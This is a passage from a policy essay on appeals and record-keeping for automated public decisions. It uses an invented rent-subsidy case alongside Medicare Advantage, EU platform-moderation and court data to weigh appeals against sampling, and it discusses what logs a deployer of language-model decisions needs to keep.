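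In the invented city, the software refuses 4,000 applications a year, 600 of them wrongly. If 30 percent of the wrongly refused applicants appeal and 10 percent of the rightly refused do, there are 180 appeals from the first group and 340 from the second, or 520 in all, an appeal rate of 13 percent. If the reviewer reverses 80 percent of the wrong refusals that are appealed and 10 percent of the right ones, 144 households get a subsidy they qualify for and 34 get one they don't.

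The table compares this with a reviewer of the same quality who checks every refusal, and with a year in which only 5 percent of wrongly refused people appeal. All the figures are invented.

| Design | Reviews | Wrong refusals left | Wrong grants on review | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 600 | 0 | 600 |
| Appeals only, 30% of the wrongly refused appeal | 520 | 456 | 34 | 490 |
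| Appeals only, 5% of the wrongly refused appeal | 370 | 576 | 34 | 610 |
| Review of every refusal | 4,000 | 120 | 340 | 460 |

Appeals do very well on total errors, since checking every refusal takes 3,480 more reviews and removes only 30 more errors, or one for every 116 extra reviews. But the total gives equal weight to wrongly refusing a family rent money and wrongly granting it. Appeals leave 456 qualifying households without a subsidy, compared with 120 if an official checks every refusal. If the city considers a wrong refusal twice as bad as a wrong grant, the weighted error total is 946 for appeals and 580 for full review, so the remaining argument for appeals is that they cost less.

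The result depends heavily on who appeals. If 5 percent of appellants were wrongly refused, the reviewer corrects 24 wrong refusals but wrongly grants 34 other claims, so the city would have made fewer errors with no appeals. The break-even point is about 7 percent. The woman with the one-off payment may never appeal if the refusal letter says only that her income is too high, because she might reasonably assume the city has a rule about one-off payments.

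It also depends on the reviewer being equally accurate in both designs, which is doubtful. An appellant can explain the 500, but an official checking refusals in bulk sees the 2,900 that the software recorded and may have no reason to question it. If the official catches only 60 percent of wrong refusals, checking everything leaves 580 errors, more than the 490 under appeals. At that rate, checking everything would create more errors than it corrected if the official wrongly reversed more than about 14 percent of the correct refusals.

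None of these designs covers applications that the software wrongly approved. Those households have no reason to appeal, and neither do the 34 who won an appeal they should have lost. The EU's rules for online platforms avoid part of this problem, because people who report a post can challenge a decision to leave it up. Rent subsidies have no obvious equivalent, except perhaps where the budget is fixed and a wrong approval pushes the next household off the list.

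### Huq's case against individual appeals

Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, thinks people should not have a general right to a human decision, and is wary of giving each of them an appeal to a person. *A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq 2020) examines four possible grounds for such a right: that people are more accurate than machines, that those affected have an interest in taking part and hearing reasons, that the state owes everyone reasoned and individual treatment, and that machine decisions have bad effects on society at large. Huq finds that none justifies a general right.

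Accuracy is the ground that matters most for appeals. *When a machine does you wrong, what should you do*, Huq's shorter essay on appeals in Psyche, cites research beginning with Meehl in 1954, which found that adding human review even to a simple statistical tool tends to produce more mistakes. The 2020 article mentions that Flint, Michigan, stopped using a very effective tool for locating defective water pipes after residents objected and went back to human judgment, which found far fewer of them.

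Huq also argues that some people are more likely to appeal than others. In 2020 the International Baccalaureate cancelled its exams and estimated the grades of about 175,000 students, partly from their schools' past results. Students could not appeal the predictive part. If they could have, Huq argues, richer families would probably have appealed more often, whether or not the estimate was wrong. Some would have won higher grades for children who had been graded correctly, and no one would have appealed a grade that was too high. Poorer students would have been left with most of the uncorrected errors, and the total number of errors might have risen. The 5 percent row in the table shows the same effect for rent subsidies.

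Huq thinks taking part in a decision is not always a benefit. *A Right to a Better Decision*, a 2024 essay in The Regulatory Review by the law professor Cary Coglianese, quotes a passage in which Huq describes the indignity of having a powerful stranger hear your failings and quickly rank you. A machine, by contrast, does not dislike anyone. Huq also points out that officials often act without giving reasons, as when police stop someone in the street. Coglianese agrees with Huq on nearly everything, and adds that eBay settles many disputes between buyers and sellers automatically and that users who go through this process are more likely to return than those who never had a dispute.

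Huq proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead of a right to a human one. In statistics, a tool is well calibrated if, for example, about 70 percent of the people it rates as 70 percent likely to repay a loan do repay it. Huq uses the phrase more broadly, to include due process, privacy and equality. People would challenge the system as a whole, on the grounds that its error rate is too high, that vulnerable groups bear more of the errors, or that the designer could have used something better. Huq would enforce this right mainly through compulsory audits or an ombudsman. Huq thinks software should not decide at all where there is nothing measurable to predict or where the decision is a moral one.

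Michigan's unemployment agency is the hardest case for this argument. Its MiDAS system started looking for fraud in October 2013, and the agency's revenue rose from $3 million to $69 million because state law sets heavy penalties for fraud. Psyche reports that about 85 percent of MiDAS's 40,195 fraud flags between 2013 and 2015 were false, while *Inalienable Due Process in an Age of AI* gives 93 percent. When staff worked with the system during the same period, about 44 percent of the fraud findings were false. Huq calls this not much better than flipping a coin, and doubts that any affordable system could detect fraud reliably.

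But the 44 percent error rate with staff involved is about half the 85 percent rate without them. If staff had worked on all 40,195 claims and done equally well, Michigan would have falsely accused about 16,500 fewer people. Staff may have had easier cases, so the real difference could be smaller. Still, these figures do little to support the claim that people make a bad automated system worse. An audit should certainly have caught MiDAS's errors, as Huq would say, but the agency that could have ordered one was making money from them, so the accused may have been the only people with a reason to object.

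Research since Meehl has mostly compared people and formulas at predicting an outcome from similar information. Working out whether a household earned 2,400 or 2,900 last month is a different task, and the applicant can bring a document that the software never saw. Huq's own article describes Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who lost out on federal housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. One official investigated and found the error. Huq's argument is much stronger for risk scores, where a reviewer often has only a hunch to add. Experiments on reviewers can help distinguish the two kinds of task.

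Audits also leave individual errors uncorrected, which is why Kaminski and Urban want an individual right as well. But Huq is right that complaints give a distorted picture of how a system performs, so a city needs both appeals and a way to find errors that no one reports. Unequal access also depends partly on how the appeals process is designed. Free assistance, a clear refusal letter and a form that takes ten minutes would probably help poorer applicants more than richer ones.

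### What appeal and overturn rates measure

Health insurance has some of the best public figures on how often people appeal and win. Medicare Advantage is the privately run version of Medicare, the US public insurance for older and disabled people, and its members often need the insurer's approval before treatment. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the health-policy research organisation KFF, reports that insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests in 2024. People appealed 11.5 percent of those denials, up from 7.5 percent in 2019, and insurers fully or partly overturned 80.7 percent of the denials appealed. Some insurers use AI to review requests, but the data don't show which denials involved it.

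Appeals reversed roughly 380,000 of the 4.1 million denials, or 9 percent. If all of those reversed denials were mistakes, the overall error rate would be 9 percent if everyone who didn't appeal was rightly denied, and 98 percent if they were all wrongly denied. The figures therefore don't establish whether most denials were wrong, but the true rate is presumably much nearer 9 percent, since doctors and patients have more reason to fight a denial they think is wrong.

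KFF also notes that the original request may have lacked a document, in which case the insurer may have been right to deny it on the information it had and to approve it later. A deployer should record the reason for each reversal so that it can distinguish software errors from missing documents, which a better form might prevent.

A high overturn rate does not reliably go with a low appeal rate, as it would if only the most confident people appealed. At Kaiser, people appealed only 1.6 percent of denials and won 51 percent of the time, the lowest rate among the insurers. Centene overturned 95.5 percent of appealed denials. In traditional Medicare, which the government runs, people appealed 6.4 percent of denials in 2022 and won 28.7 percent of those appeals. Within Medicare, medical equipment had a very low appeal rate (1.5 percent) and a high overturn rate (63.9 percent), while ambulance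 transport had a high appeal rate (19.6 percent) and a low overturn rate (26.3 percent). These rates combine how often the first decision is wrong, who appeals, what they add, and how generous the reviewer is, and an outsider can't separate these factors.

Figures for online platforms in the EU are similarly mixed. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), platforms reversed 30 percent of the 165 million decisions that users appealed through internal complaint systems. Outside dispute bodies overturn a larger share, and in the first half of 2025 they decided against Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in 52 percent of closed cases.

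Appeals Centre Europe, one of these bodies, received more than 24,000 disputes between April 2025 and March 2026, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). About half were within its scope, and it made over 10,200 decisions. When it could see the content, it overturned the platform 59 percent of the time. The rate was 63 percent for posts that platforms had left up, 52 percent for posts they had removed, and 35 percent for the small number of suspended accounts it could examine. In the other 72 percent of its decisions, the platform never sent the content, and the Appeals Centre ruled for the user by default. Counting those defaults as reversals would give an overturn rate of 88 percent, mostly from cases that no one had examined.

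Eder, Russo and colleagues, in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, report the same difficulty at User Rights, the German dispute body where some of them work. User Rights found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4 percent of concluded cases in 2025, and in 72.1 percent of those where it reviewed the substance. They also report that TikTok carried out close to 90 percent of User Rights' recommendations, while Meta's platforms carried out about 13 percent. A reversal does little for the user if the platform doesn't carry it out, so a report on appeals should include the share of reversals that took effect.

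In the invented city, the software makes 600 wrong refusals in both years. The overturn rate falls only because fewer of the wrongly refused applicants appeal. When 30 percent of them appeal, the reviewer reverses 178 of 520 appealed refusals, or 34 percent. When 5 percent appeal, the reviewer reverses 58 of 370, or 16 percent. A manager who looks only at the overturn rate could conclude that the software has improved a lot.

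### Sampling the refusals nobody appeals

A deployer can estimate how many of its refusals are wrong by carefully checking a random sample of them, including ones no one has appealed. For a 2022 report, the US health department's Office of Inspector General (OIG) took a random sample of 250 prior-authorisation denials that 15 of the largest Medicare Advantage insurers had issued in the first week of June 2019. Coding experts reviewed every case file, and physicians examined some of the medical records. The reviewers concluded that 13 percent of the denied requests met Medicare's coverage rules, so the insurers should probably have approved them.

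KFF found that over 80 percent of appeals succeeded in the same year. The two figures don't measure exactly the same thing, since an appeal can succeed because of a new document, but that would explain little of the gap if appellants were typical. The gap suggests that the people who appeal mostly have good cases, much as Shavell's theory predicts. Only 7.5 percent of denials were appealed and about 80 percent of those were reversed, so appeals changed some 6 percent of all denials. Even if every reversed denial had been wrong, about half of the wrong denials estimated from the sample would have stood.

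In the invented city, households appeal 520 refusals in the year and leave 3,480 unappealed, of which 420, or 12 percent, are wrong. If the city drew 300 of the unappealed refusals at random and asked each household for its payslips, it should find about 36 errors. Chance could move the estimated error rate between roughly 8 and 16 percent, which is accurate enough to show that wrong refusals far outnumber the 144 the city corrected on appeal. The sample would bring the city's total to 820 reviews a year, about a fifth of the number needed to check every refusal.

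The people who check the sample make mistakes too. If the city gave the 300 files to its ordinary reviewer, who reverses 80 percent of wrong refusals and 10 percent of right ones, the reviewer would reverse about 18.4 percent. The city can correct for this if it knows the reviewer's own error rates. It subtracts the 10 percent of right refusals that the reviewer wrongly reverses, and divides by the difference between 80 and 10 percent:

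(18.4 − 10) ÷ (80 − 10) = 0.12, or 12 percent.

To learn those two rates, the city can mix into the reviewers' caseload some cases whose correct answer it has already established by other means. This is worth doing even if the city never uses the formula, because a reviewer who reverses 10 percent of correct refusals is a problem in itself.

The city should sample approvals as well, since nobody will appeal a wrong one. It should decide beforehand what to do about the errors it finds. Correcting a wrong refusal is easy, but taking a subsidy away from a family that did nothing wrong is much harder, and after MiDAS a city would want to be cautious about demanding money back.

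Shavell would call this random monitoring, and its disadvantage is that the city pays for it every year whether or not the software works well. Appeals look cheaper partly because the affected people do some of the work. But Shavell compares the two as ways of getting an adjudicator to decide correctly. A deployer also wants to measure its errors, and appeals can't do that no matter how many people file them.

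### When AI makes appeals cheap

Shavell's argument depends on appeals taking some effort, and chatbots are reducing that effort. In *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026) collected 84 cases from 11 jurisdictions in which officials or reputable outside sources linked a surge in requests, or in their complexity, to AI. Some German social courts, which hear disputes over benefits, had a 55 percent rise in cases in 2025 and largely blamed AI-generated claims. Some letters ran to more than 4,000 pages. Dutch towns saw a similar surge in objections to property valuations. Schmitz and colleagues note that their data can't prove AI caused these surges, some of which began before ChatGPT came out.

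American court statistics are harder to explain away. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (2026) finds that the share of non-prisoner federal civil cases in which at least one party had no lawyer stayed between 9.5 and 12.1 percent from 2005 to 2022. Between fiscal 2019 and 2025, the number of such cases rose by 62 percent, while the number with lawyers on both sides fell by 3 percent. *The New Pro Se* (2026), which counts only plaintiffs without lawyers, puts their share at 11.3 percent before generative AI became widespread and 16.9 percent after. These figures cover original lawsuits, so they are evidence about appeals only by analogy.

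In Britain, people brought 2,630 claims for judicial review in the first half of 2026, compared with 3,647 in the whole of 2025. *Rising Caseloads in Judicial Review* (Guy and Tomlinson, 2026) reports that the judge in charge of the Administrative Court suspects that people without lawyers are using AI to file. It adds that the numbers look less dramatic next to those of the mid-2010s. Complaints to the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions, rose by 54 percent in 2025, and *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role* (The Brussels Times) reports that chatbots are sending people there. Paula Sussex, the ombudsman for the British government and health service, told a UK Parliament committee that her staff can see the use of AI tools in their casework.

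Suppose that in the invented city, with chatbots to help, 60 percent of wrongly refused applicants appeal, as do 50 percent of rightly refused ones. The reviewer now has 2,060 appeals instead of 520, and the total number of errors falls only from 490 to 482. But the number of qualifying households without a subsidy falls from 456 to 312, because 144 more of them appealed and won, while wrong grants rise from 34 to 170. Some of the appeals flooding an agency will come from people who should have appealed all along. This is also a partial answer to Huq, since a free chatbot narrows the gap between applicants who can afford advice and those who can't.

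Agencies can put up a barrier quickly, and Schmitz and colleagues found that governments had done so in 14 of the 84 cases. They expect fees and similar measures to work, but also to keep out poorer and less digitally skilled people, and they note that many jurisdictions forbid fees for welfare applications. A fee is a particularly bad idea for a rent subsidy, where everyone with a good case has an income of 2,500 a month or less. It would select for people who can spare the money, while Shavell wanted it to select for people with good cases. It also wouldn't limit length, so someone could still send a 4,000-page letter.

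Shavell's 2009 paper has the more promising idea of letting appellants choose a quick preliminary look instead of a full appeal. In its example, a full appeal costs $100,000, a preliminary look costs $20,000, and correcting an error is worth $250,000. The preliminary look reveals whether the chance of winning is 10 or 90 percent. On those figures, a full appeal is best for people who start with more than about a 69 percent chance of winning, and a preliminary look is best for those between about 23 and 69 percent. Below that, appealing isn't worthwhile. Shavell found no legal system that offers both options at the same level.

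A benefits office could do this with little staff time. The appeal form could list every payment the software counted and ask the applicant to mark any that were not regular income. An official could then spend two minutes on each form and fully review any appeal in which a marked payment is large enough to change the result. The woman would mark the 500, which would lower her recorded income from 2,900 to 2,400, under the limit. The short form leaves little room for chatbot-written padding, and the applicant doesn't need a chatbot to fill it in.

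## Keeping a record a reviewer can check

The short appeal form can list every payment the software counted only if the software saved that list when it refused the application. During a trial, a court reporter takes down the testimony and a clerk files the exhibits, which creates a record. Software saves only what its designers chose to save, and the rest may be impossible to recover by the time someone appeals.

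### Why courts confine appeals to the record

American courts limit both the evidence and the reasons that the two sides can use on review. The rule against new evidence pushes both sides to prepare properly for trial. It also protects the winner, who could cross-examine a witness at trial but not on appeal, and it is fair to the trial judge, who can't be blamed for overlooking evidence that nobody presented.

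Courts sometimes consider evidence that was not in the original record. In England, under *Ladd v Marshall* (1954), a party introducing new evidence on appeal has traditionally had to show that it could not have been obtained for the trial with reasonable diligence, that it would probably have an important influence on the result, and that it is apparently credible. In US federal courts, the party usually takes newly discovered evidence back to the trial judge within a year of the judgment. A court reviewing a Social Security decision can send the case back to the agency if the new evidence is material and the claimant had a good reason for not producing it earlier.

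A court judges a government agency's decision on the grounds the agency gave when it made the decision (Brandes 2026, *Record Sufficiency*). In 2017, for example, the US Department of Homeland Security ended DACA, a program that shielded people brought to the country as children from deportation. Nine months later, a new secretary offered further reasons, which the Supreme Court refused to consider in 2020. As Brandes recounts, the Court held that the rule keeps agencies accountable and spares everyone else from having to respond to changing reasons. The agency could have elaborated on its original reason, or used new reasons to make a new decision that people could then have challenged.

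There are exceptions here too. If an agency's explanation has too little detail to review, the court can ask for more. If there is strong evidence of bad faith, the court can examine whether the stated reason was the real one, as the Supreme Court did in 2019 when it found that the government's reason for adding a citizenship question to the census was contrived.

### Whether to close the record for automated decisions

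A city could reasonably want a closed record for its own appeals. If applicants can add documents later, they have less reason to fill in the application carefully, and reviewers have to check whether the new documents are genuine. And when an appeal succeeds because of a new payslip, the city learns little about whether the software made a mistake with the information it had.

But a closed record is fair only if the person had a proper chance to contribute to it. No one asked the woman in the invented city about the 500, so a reviewer limited to what the software had recorded would have to confirm the refusal.

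Landau and colleagues recommend that people be able to raise factors that the automated process left out, if the legal standard makes them relevant. If the law asks whether a treatment is medically necessary, meeting the software's criteria should not be the only way to prove it. The Colorado Department of Law's August draft gives a similar example, in which a landlord's software counts a tenant's past lease violations but has no record that an investigation cleared the tenant of some of them. Auditing the software would not supply that fact, so the reviewer has to consider the tenant's evidence.

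The best solution is to make the deployer defend the decision on the grounds it stored at the time, while letting the affected person add evidence. The deployer has no good claim to equal treatment, because it designed the form, chose the data and made the decision without a hearing.

One objection is that the deployer may find a good reason for refusing only after it has refused. Suppose the reviewer accepts that the 500 was a one-off payment, but finds that the woman also receives 200 a month from a lodger, so her income is 2,600. The city should not have to pay her a subsidy she doesn't qualify for. It can withdraw the first refusal and issue a new one that she can appeal, as the Supreme Court allows agencies to do. But it should have to raise every ground it knows of at the same time, so that it can't keep refusing her for different reasons.

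The objection about careless applications is stronger when the form asked a clear question. If it asked applicants to mark any one-off payments and warned them what would happen if they didn't, the city could use the diligence test from *Ladd v Marshall*. Even then, ignoring a genuine payslip makes little sense, because the applicant would apply again. A fairer penalty would be to start the subsidy on the day the evidence arrived instead of the day of the application.

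The reviewer should keep the original file intact and store later documents separately, with the date each one arrived. They can then decide whether the software was wrong given the information it had, which matters to the people who maintain it, and whether the refusal is wrong given the information now available, which matters to the applicant.

### What to store for each decision

*Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) suggests recording a model's inputs, outputs and parameters, how the system presented information to its users, and what happened afterwards, including how the organisation communicated the decision and any further processes the decision triggered. For example, software that refuses a subsidy might also alert a landlord, and a reviewer who reverses the refusal needs to know about the alert. For a system like the city's, the record should contain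 at least the following.

| What to store | What it lets a reviewer do |
|---|---|
| Each input, its source, and its value both as received and as the software used it | Find data-entry errors and wrong classifications |
| The version of the rule or policy in force | Apply the rules that applied on the day |
| The version and settings of the software or model | Repeat the calculation |
| The score and threshold, or the figure and limit | See how close the case was |
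| The output and the letter sent to the person | Compare the decision with its explanation |
| The time of each step | Detect entries that someone added later |
| What any official saw, did and changed | Judge whether a person really took part |
| Actions that followed the decision | Undo the consequences |

Organisations often neglect the part of the record about officials, but a Colorado deployer will need it to rebut the presumption that software influenced its decision. Contestability's *Making review rights usable* summarises a comment that its author, Kerry Thornhill, filed on the Colorado rules. The comment asks for records, made at the time, of what the human decision-maker actually considered. The Colorado Department of Law's August draft required the deployer to keep a similar record of the later review, with the reviewer's identity, authority and training, the times of the review,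 the evidence available, the result, and a written justification.

Here is what the city's entry for the woman might look like. All the details are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Application | No. 20417, received March 3 |
| Month checked | February |
| Deposit 1 | 1,200 on February 6 from employer. Bank's label: salary. Used as: regular income |
| Deposit 2 | 500 on February 13 from insurer. Bank's label: claim settlement. Used as: regular income |
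| Deposit 3 | 1,200 on February 20 from employer. Bank's label: salary. Used as: regular income |
| Policy | Subsidy rules, version 7: limit applies to regular monthly income |
| Software | Income module 3.2: adds all deposits in the month |
| Calculation | 1,200 + 500 + 1,200 = 2,900; limit 2,500 |
| Output | Refuse, March 4, 02:14 |
| Official involved | None |
| Letter | Sent March 4: "Your income is above the limit" |

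If the city had saved only the calculated income, the limit and the output, the refusal would look correct. The line for the second deposit shows that the software counted the 500 as regular income, although the bank had labelled it a claim settlement. Without the settlement, her income is 2,400. The entry also indicates that the fault is in the code, because the policy covers regular income but the module adds every deposit. If the bank had labelled the 500 as salary, the reviewer would look for a data error instead.

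The record doesn't quite settle the case, because some insurers pay disability benefits every month and a reviewer can't tell from February alone whether this payment will recur. The woman could settle it by sending her January and March statements. This is another reason to let her add evidence, and the entry shows which evidence to ask for.

### When the software is a language model

Suppose the city replaces its income module with a language model that reads the bank statements and writes a decision, or with an agent, meaning a model that works through several steps and can use other software. The city then needs to store more:

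- the full prompt, including the city's standing instructions
- the text of every document the system retrieved, since a web page or database entry may change later
- each call to another program, with the result that came back
- the exact model version and the sampling settings, which control how much chance enters into the choice of each word
- the complete output, and whatever step turned that text into a refusal

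Landau and colleagues consider a system contestable only if the same inputs produce the same output at the time of the challenge. Ordinary software such as the income module can meet this requirement if the city keeps the old version, but a language model may not. Models usually choose each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls the amount of randomness. Setting it to zero removes the deliberate randomness, but results can still vary. In 2025, Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab sent one model the same prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. They traced the variation to the server, which processes requests from many users in batches. The size of the batch slightly alters the rounding in the arithmetic, which can change the word the model chooses. They fixed this by rewriting parts of the software, which made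 the model slower, but a city that rents a model from a provider can't do that itself. The provider may also have retired the model by the time of the appeal.

The city therefore has to keep the original output. A new run might approve the application or refuse it for a different reason, and neither result would show what happened the first time.

Repeated runs still show how stable the result is. Suppose a reviewer feeds the stored inputs to the same model version 100 times, and 70 runs refuse the woman while 30 approve her. Allowing for chance, the model refuses her between 61 and 79 percent of the time. Another applicant with identical papers could easily have received the subsidy, so there is good reason not to rely on the refusal. A single run could mislead the reviewer, because 70 percent of the time it would refuse again and seem to confirm the decision. At that rate, ten runs would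 all refuse only about 3 percent of the time.

A stable result can still be wrong, though, since the faulty income module would refuse her 100 times out of 100. A vote of 70 to 30 also doesn't mean that the refusal is 70 percent likely to be right, because all the runs may share the same misreading. The city could use this test before it issues a decision, running each case ten times and sending any split result to an official. It should save every run, or someone could rerun a case until the model gave the answer they wanted.

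*Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) notes that a provider with thorough logs can still be unable to say which retrieved document, tool call or model step determined the result. The reviewer can investigate by changing one input at a time and rerunning the decision. If refusals fall from 70 to 5 in 100 runs when the reviewer deletes the insurance payment, the payment caused most of them.

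*From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues that a record can prove a legal finding only if it connects the events to the legal category in question, and that making the record tamper-proof doesn't supply that connection. Suppose a tamper-proof log shows that an official opened the woman's file at 9:14 and closed it 20 seconds later. The log doesn't establish that the official's involvement was "meaningful", which is the test in UK law. For that, it would need to record which documents the official opened and what they concluded from them.

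### Ten questions for a record

Under Brandes's test, a record is sufficient if it is true and if someone who has only the record and the items it cites can explain the decision, tell how far to rely on it, reproduce it (or see why that isn't possible) and challenge it. Brandes derives ten questions from these uses, arguing that a reader missing any one answer can no longer do at least one of these things. The table applies the questions to the woman's case.

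| Question | Answer in the invented case |
|---|---|
| Who asserted what? | The applicant, that she qualifies for a subsidy |
| Why was the matter not already settled? | It was unclear whether the 500 was regular income |
| What material did the decision rest on? | Three deposits in February |
| Who or what decided? | Income module 3.2, with no official |
| Which rule applied, and how? | The limit on regular monthly income, applied to all deposits |
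| What was the result, and what does it cover? | Refusal of this application |
| What does the result not establish? | That she misreported her income |
| What must stay true for it to hold? | That February was a typical month |
| Can someone repeat the decision? | Yes, with the stored deposits and module 3.2 |
| How can she challenge it? | By an appeal to the city's reviewer, for example on the ground that a payment was not regular |

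The seventh question is easy to overlook, but after MiDAS any benefits record should include it. A refusal for excess income is not a finding of fraud, and the file should make that clear to another department that reads it later.

The second question is harder to answer automatically, so the city should store the full record for every refusal and not rely on the software to identify the simple cases. Brandes says an ordinary event log is enough if nothing was unsettled, and the city could argue that comparing an income with a limit is mechanical. But the software did not detect that the 500 was doubtful, so it would have left this question blank in the cases where the answer matters.

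Brandes also tested how much a computer can check. Brandes made 164 faulty versions of three invented records, each version with one defect. A standard format check caught all 51 that lacked a required section and none of the other 113. It even accepted a record whose fields for answering the ten questions were all empty. Three further checks caught the rest, as Brandes had designed them to do, but two other records passed everything. One falsely reported a split vote as unanimous. The other accurately recorded a wrong decision, in which a system had flagged a change to a clinical trial under a rule that covered only changes made after the trial began. That record listed the dates, so a reader who applied the rule could find the mistake, and the woman's entry works in the same way.

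Records from real systems fall well short of this standard. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to send statements of reasons for their moderation decisions to a public database. Brandes examined 25 of these statements, each from a different platform, and 18 had no free text explaining why the post or item broke the rule. One had only the French word for "empty" in the required field for facts. Another included a note that its date had been copied from the decision date so that the upload would work. None named a way to challenge the decision. The law requires platforms to include that information in the version they send to the user, which Brandes did not examine. The sample is small, and a language model did the coding, which Brandes then checked. Brandes also didn't test whether better records help reviewers catch more mistakes, which a city would most want to know before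 paying for them.

A false record is a more serious problem than an empty one. Brandes cites a survey of 100 practitioners by Chappidi and colleagues, in which some described colleagues falsifying records, in one account by changing them in bulk before an audit and changing them back afterwards. A questionnaire like the one in Moreira, Palatkina and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI Systems Must Be Contestable*, which scores a system's traceability on such things as how detailed its logs are and how long the organisation keeps them, wouldn't detect this. The reviewer needs something the deployer didn't write. In the woman's case that is easy, because the bank has its own copy of the deposits. (Whether the reasons in a record are the true ones is a separate problem, which better logging doesn't solve.)

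### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have technical documentation (Article 11) and to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime (Article 12). Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws provide otherwise. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed them to December 2, 2027 for uses such as benefits and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

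The logging duty may not help an appellant much. Article 12 is mainly about detecting risks and monitoring how the system performs, so a log could satisfy it without containing everything a reviewer needs for one person's case. Six months is also short, since a person might take three months to find advice and appeal, and the city might take another four to answer. The woman might have no claim to a log at all, because the act doesn't normally cover software that only follows rules written by people, such as adding up deposits. If a trained model had classified her payments, the act would probably apply.

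Colorado's three-year retention period for deployers is more useful because it runs from the decision. But the act covers records "reasonably necessary to demonstrate compliance", and its examples are version identifiers, changelogs and documentation of changes made to reduce risks. It doesn't expressly mention each person's inputs and outputs. Reviewers must consider "available" evidence, so a deployer that deletes evidence early may make its own reviews easier. The developer's three years run from the creation of the record, so its notes on a version from early 2027 could be deleted in early 2030, only weeks after a deployer used that version to refuse someone. Deployers should keep their own copies of the developer's records.

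The Dutch courts have required more disclosure. Dutch authorities granted permits using AERIUS, a program that calculates how much nitrogen a project, such as a livestock farm, will deposit on protected nature areas. Environmental groups challenged the permits, and in May 2017 the Council of State, the country's highest general administrative court, ruled that the authorities had to publish the choices, data and assumptions behind the program in full, in good time and without waiting for a request. Otherwise the two sides would be unequal, because opponents couldn't judge whether a permit was worth contesting and the court couldn't check whether it was lawful. In 2018 the Dutch Supreme Court applied similar reasoning to automated property valuations.

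The log entry shows that the module counted the woman's 500, while an AERIUS-style disclosure that the software adds all deposits would have let a tenants' group object before the city refused anyone. The city could publish that rule in one sentence, without releasing any source code.

### Privacy, cost and trade secrets

Detailed records also carry risks for the people they describe. The woman's entry reveals where she works and that she made an insurance claim, and an agent's log might contain her whole bank statement. *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* (2020) notes that storing individual decisions is expensive and can conflict with privacy laws that require organisations to delete personal data they no longer need. But it also describes a traveller whom a facial-recognition system turns away and who can't get an explanation because the system kept no log. It adds that without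 logs, it is difficult to test whether the system treats people with some skin colours worse in practice.

The conflict with privacy law is manageable. The GDPR allows organisations to keep data they need for legal claims, and the city can foresee needing its records for appeals. The city can delete each entry once the deadline for appealing has passed, keep it longer if there is a live dispute, and let only reviewers open it in the meantime. If it wants to study errors over several years, it can keep a version without names.

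Storage costs matter less for a city than for a large platform. Even at 5 megabytes per refusal, 4,000 refusals a year would take up 20 gigabytes, which fits on a phone. Changing old software to save this information costs more, so the city should put the requirement in the contract before it buys the system. It should settle trade secrets at the same time. Landau and colleagues recommend that governments not let contractors use trade secrecy claims to obstruct a challenge.

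Businesses worry about how much of the record affected people can see. Colorado's October draft gave people the final score or classification the software produced about them, and required deployers to name the sources of their data. In comments for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw argued that people could use disclosed scores to reverse-engineer a model, which would help competitors and fraudsters. Crenshaw would have deployers disclose only the categories of data behind a score and identify only the third parties that supplied data to them directly, arguing that a deployer can't trace every vendor's sources within 15 days.

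Crenshaw is probably right about tracing, as long as the direct supplier then has to say where it got the data. Disclosing only categories would defeat the purpose. The woman would learn that the city used "bank data", which she already knew, but nothing would point her to the 500. Contestability gives a similar example of a job applicant who learns only that the employer considered "employment information", when the actual reason was that the file showed four months of relevant experience and the job required twelve. Showing people their own inputs reveals very little about how a model works. If disclosure creates a real risk of fraud, as with the weights in a fraud detector, the deployer can show the information to the reviewer and withhold it from the applicant. Colorado's act lets deployers withhold trade secrets, but they have to tell the person that they have done so.

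### When the record is missing

A deployer should not benefit from losing its records. Courts sometimes presume that missing evidence would have hurt the side that should have kept it, which is called an adverse inference. The same rule for automated decisions would give deployers a strong reason to keep logs, and it would help affected people, who can't prove what the software did without records.

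Legal models range from strict to lenient. US credit bureaus have to delete a disputed item if they can't verify it. Under the Colorado Department of Law's August draft, if a deployer had no documents to support data it got from someone else, the affected person's word was enough to establish that the data was wrong. A deployer that couldn't explain how its software influenced a refusal would also have broken the draft's disclosure rules. Federal courts are more lenient in ordinary lawsuits, where they can presume that lost electronic records were unfavourable only if the party that lost them meant to deprive the other side of them.

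In benefits cases, letting everyone with a missing record win their appeal would go too far. Suppose the invented city loses a month of logs covering about 333 refusals, 50 of them wrong and 283 right. At the usual appeal rates, 15 of the wrongly refused households and 28 of the rightly refused ones appeal. If all of them win automatically, the city corrects 15 errors and creates 28 new ones. If its reviewer instead decides each appeal afresh from payslips, with the usual accuracy, the city corrects 12 errors and creates about 3.

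A sensible rule would be for the reviewer to give no weight to a refusal without a record. The city would have to show from fresh evidence that the household doesn't qualify, and accept the applicant's account of anything that only the missing log could have disproved. It should lose outright if it deleted the log after learning of the appeal. It should also lose if it never kept a log, since otherwise the cheapest system to buy would also be the hardest to challenge.

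## Giving reasons that can be tested

A log records what the software did with an application, but it doesn't commit the city to a position. In its letter, the invented city told the woman only that her income was above the limit. Holding the city to the reasons it first gave helps her only if those reasons are specific enough for her to show that they are wrong.

### Why courts hold agencies to their reasons

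Schauer's 1995 article *Giving Reasons* argued that a reason is always more general than the decision it supports. An official who refuses one applicant because insurance payouts count as income has taken a position on everyone who receives an insurance payout, and will have to explain any exception. A city might refuse one woman without much thought, but would probably think harder before announcing that it treats a payout for a burst pipe as wages.

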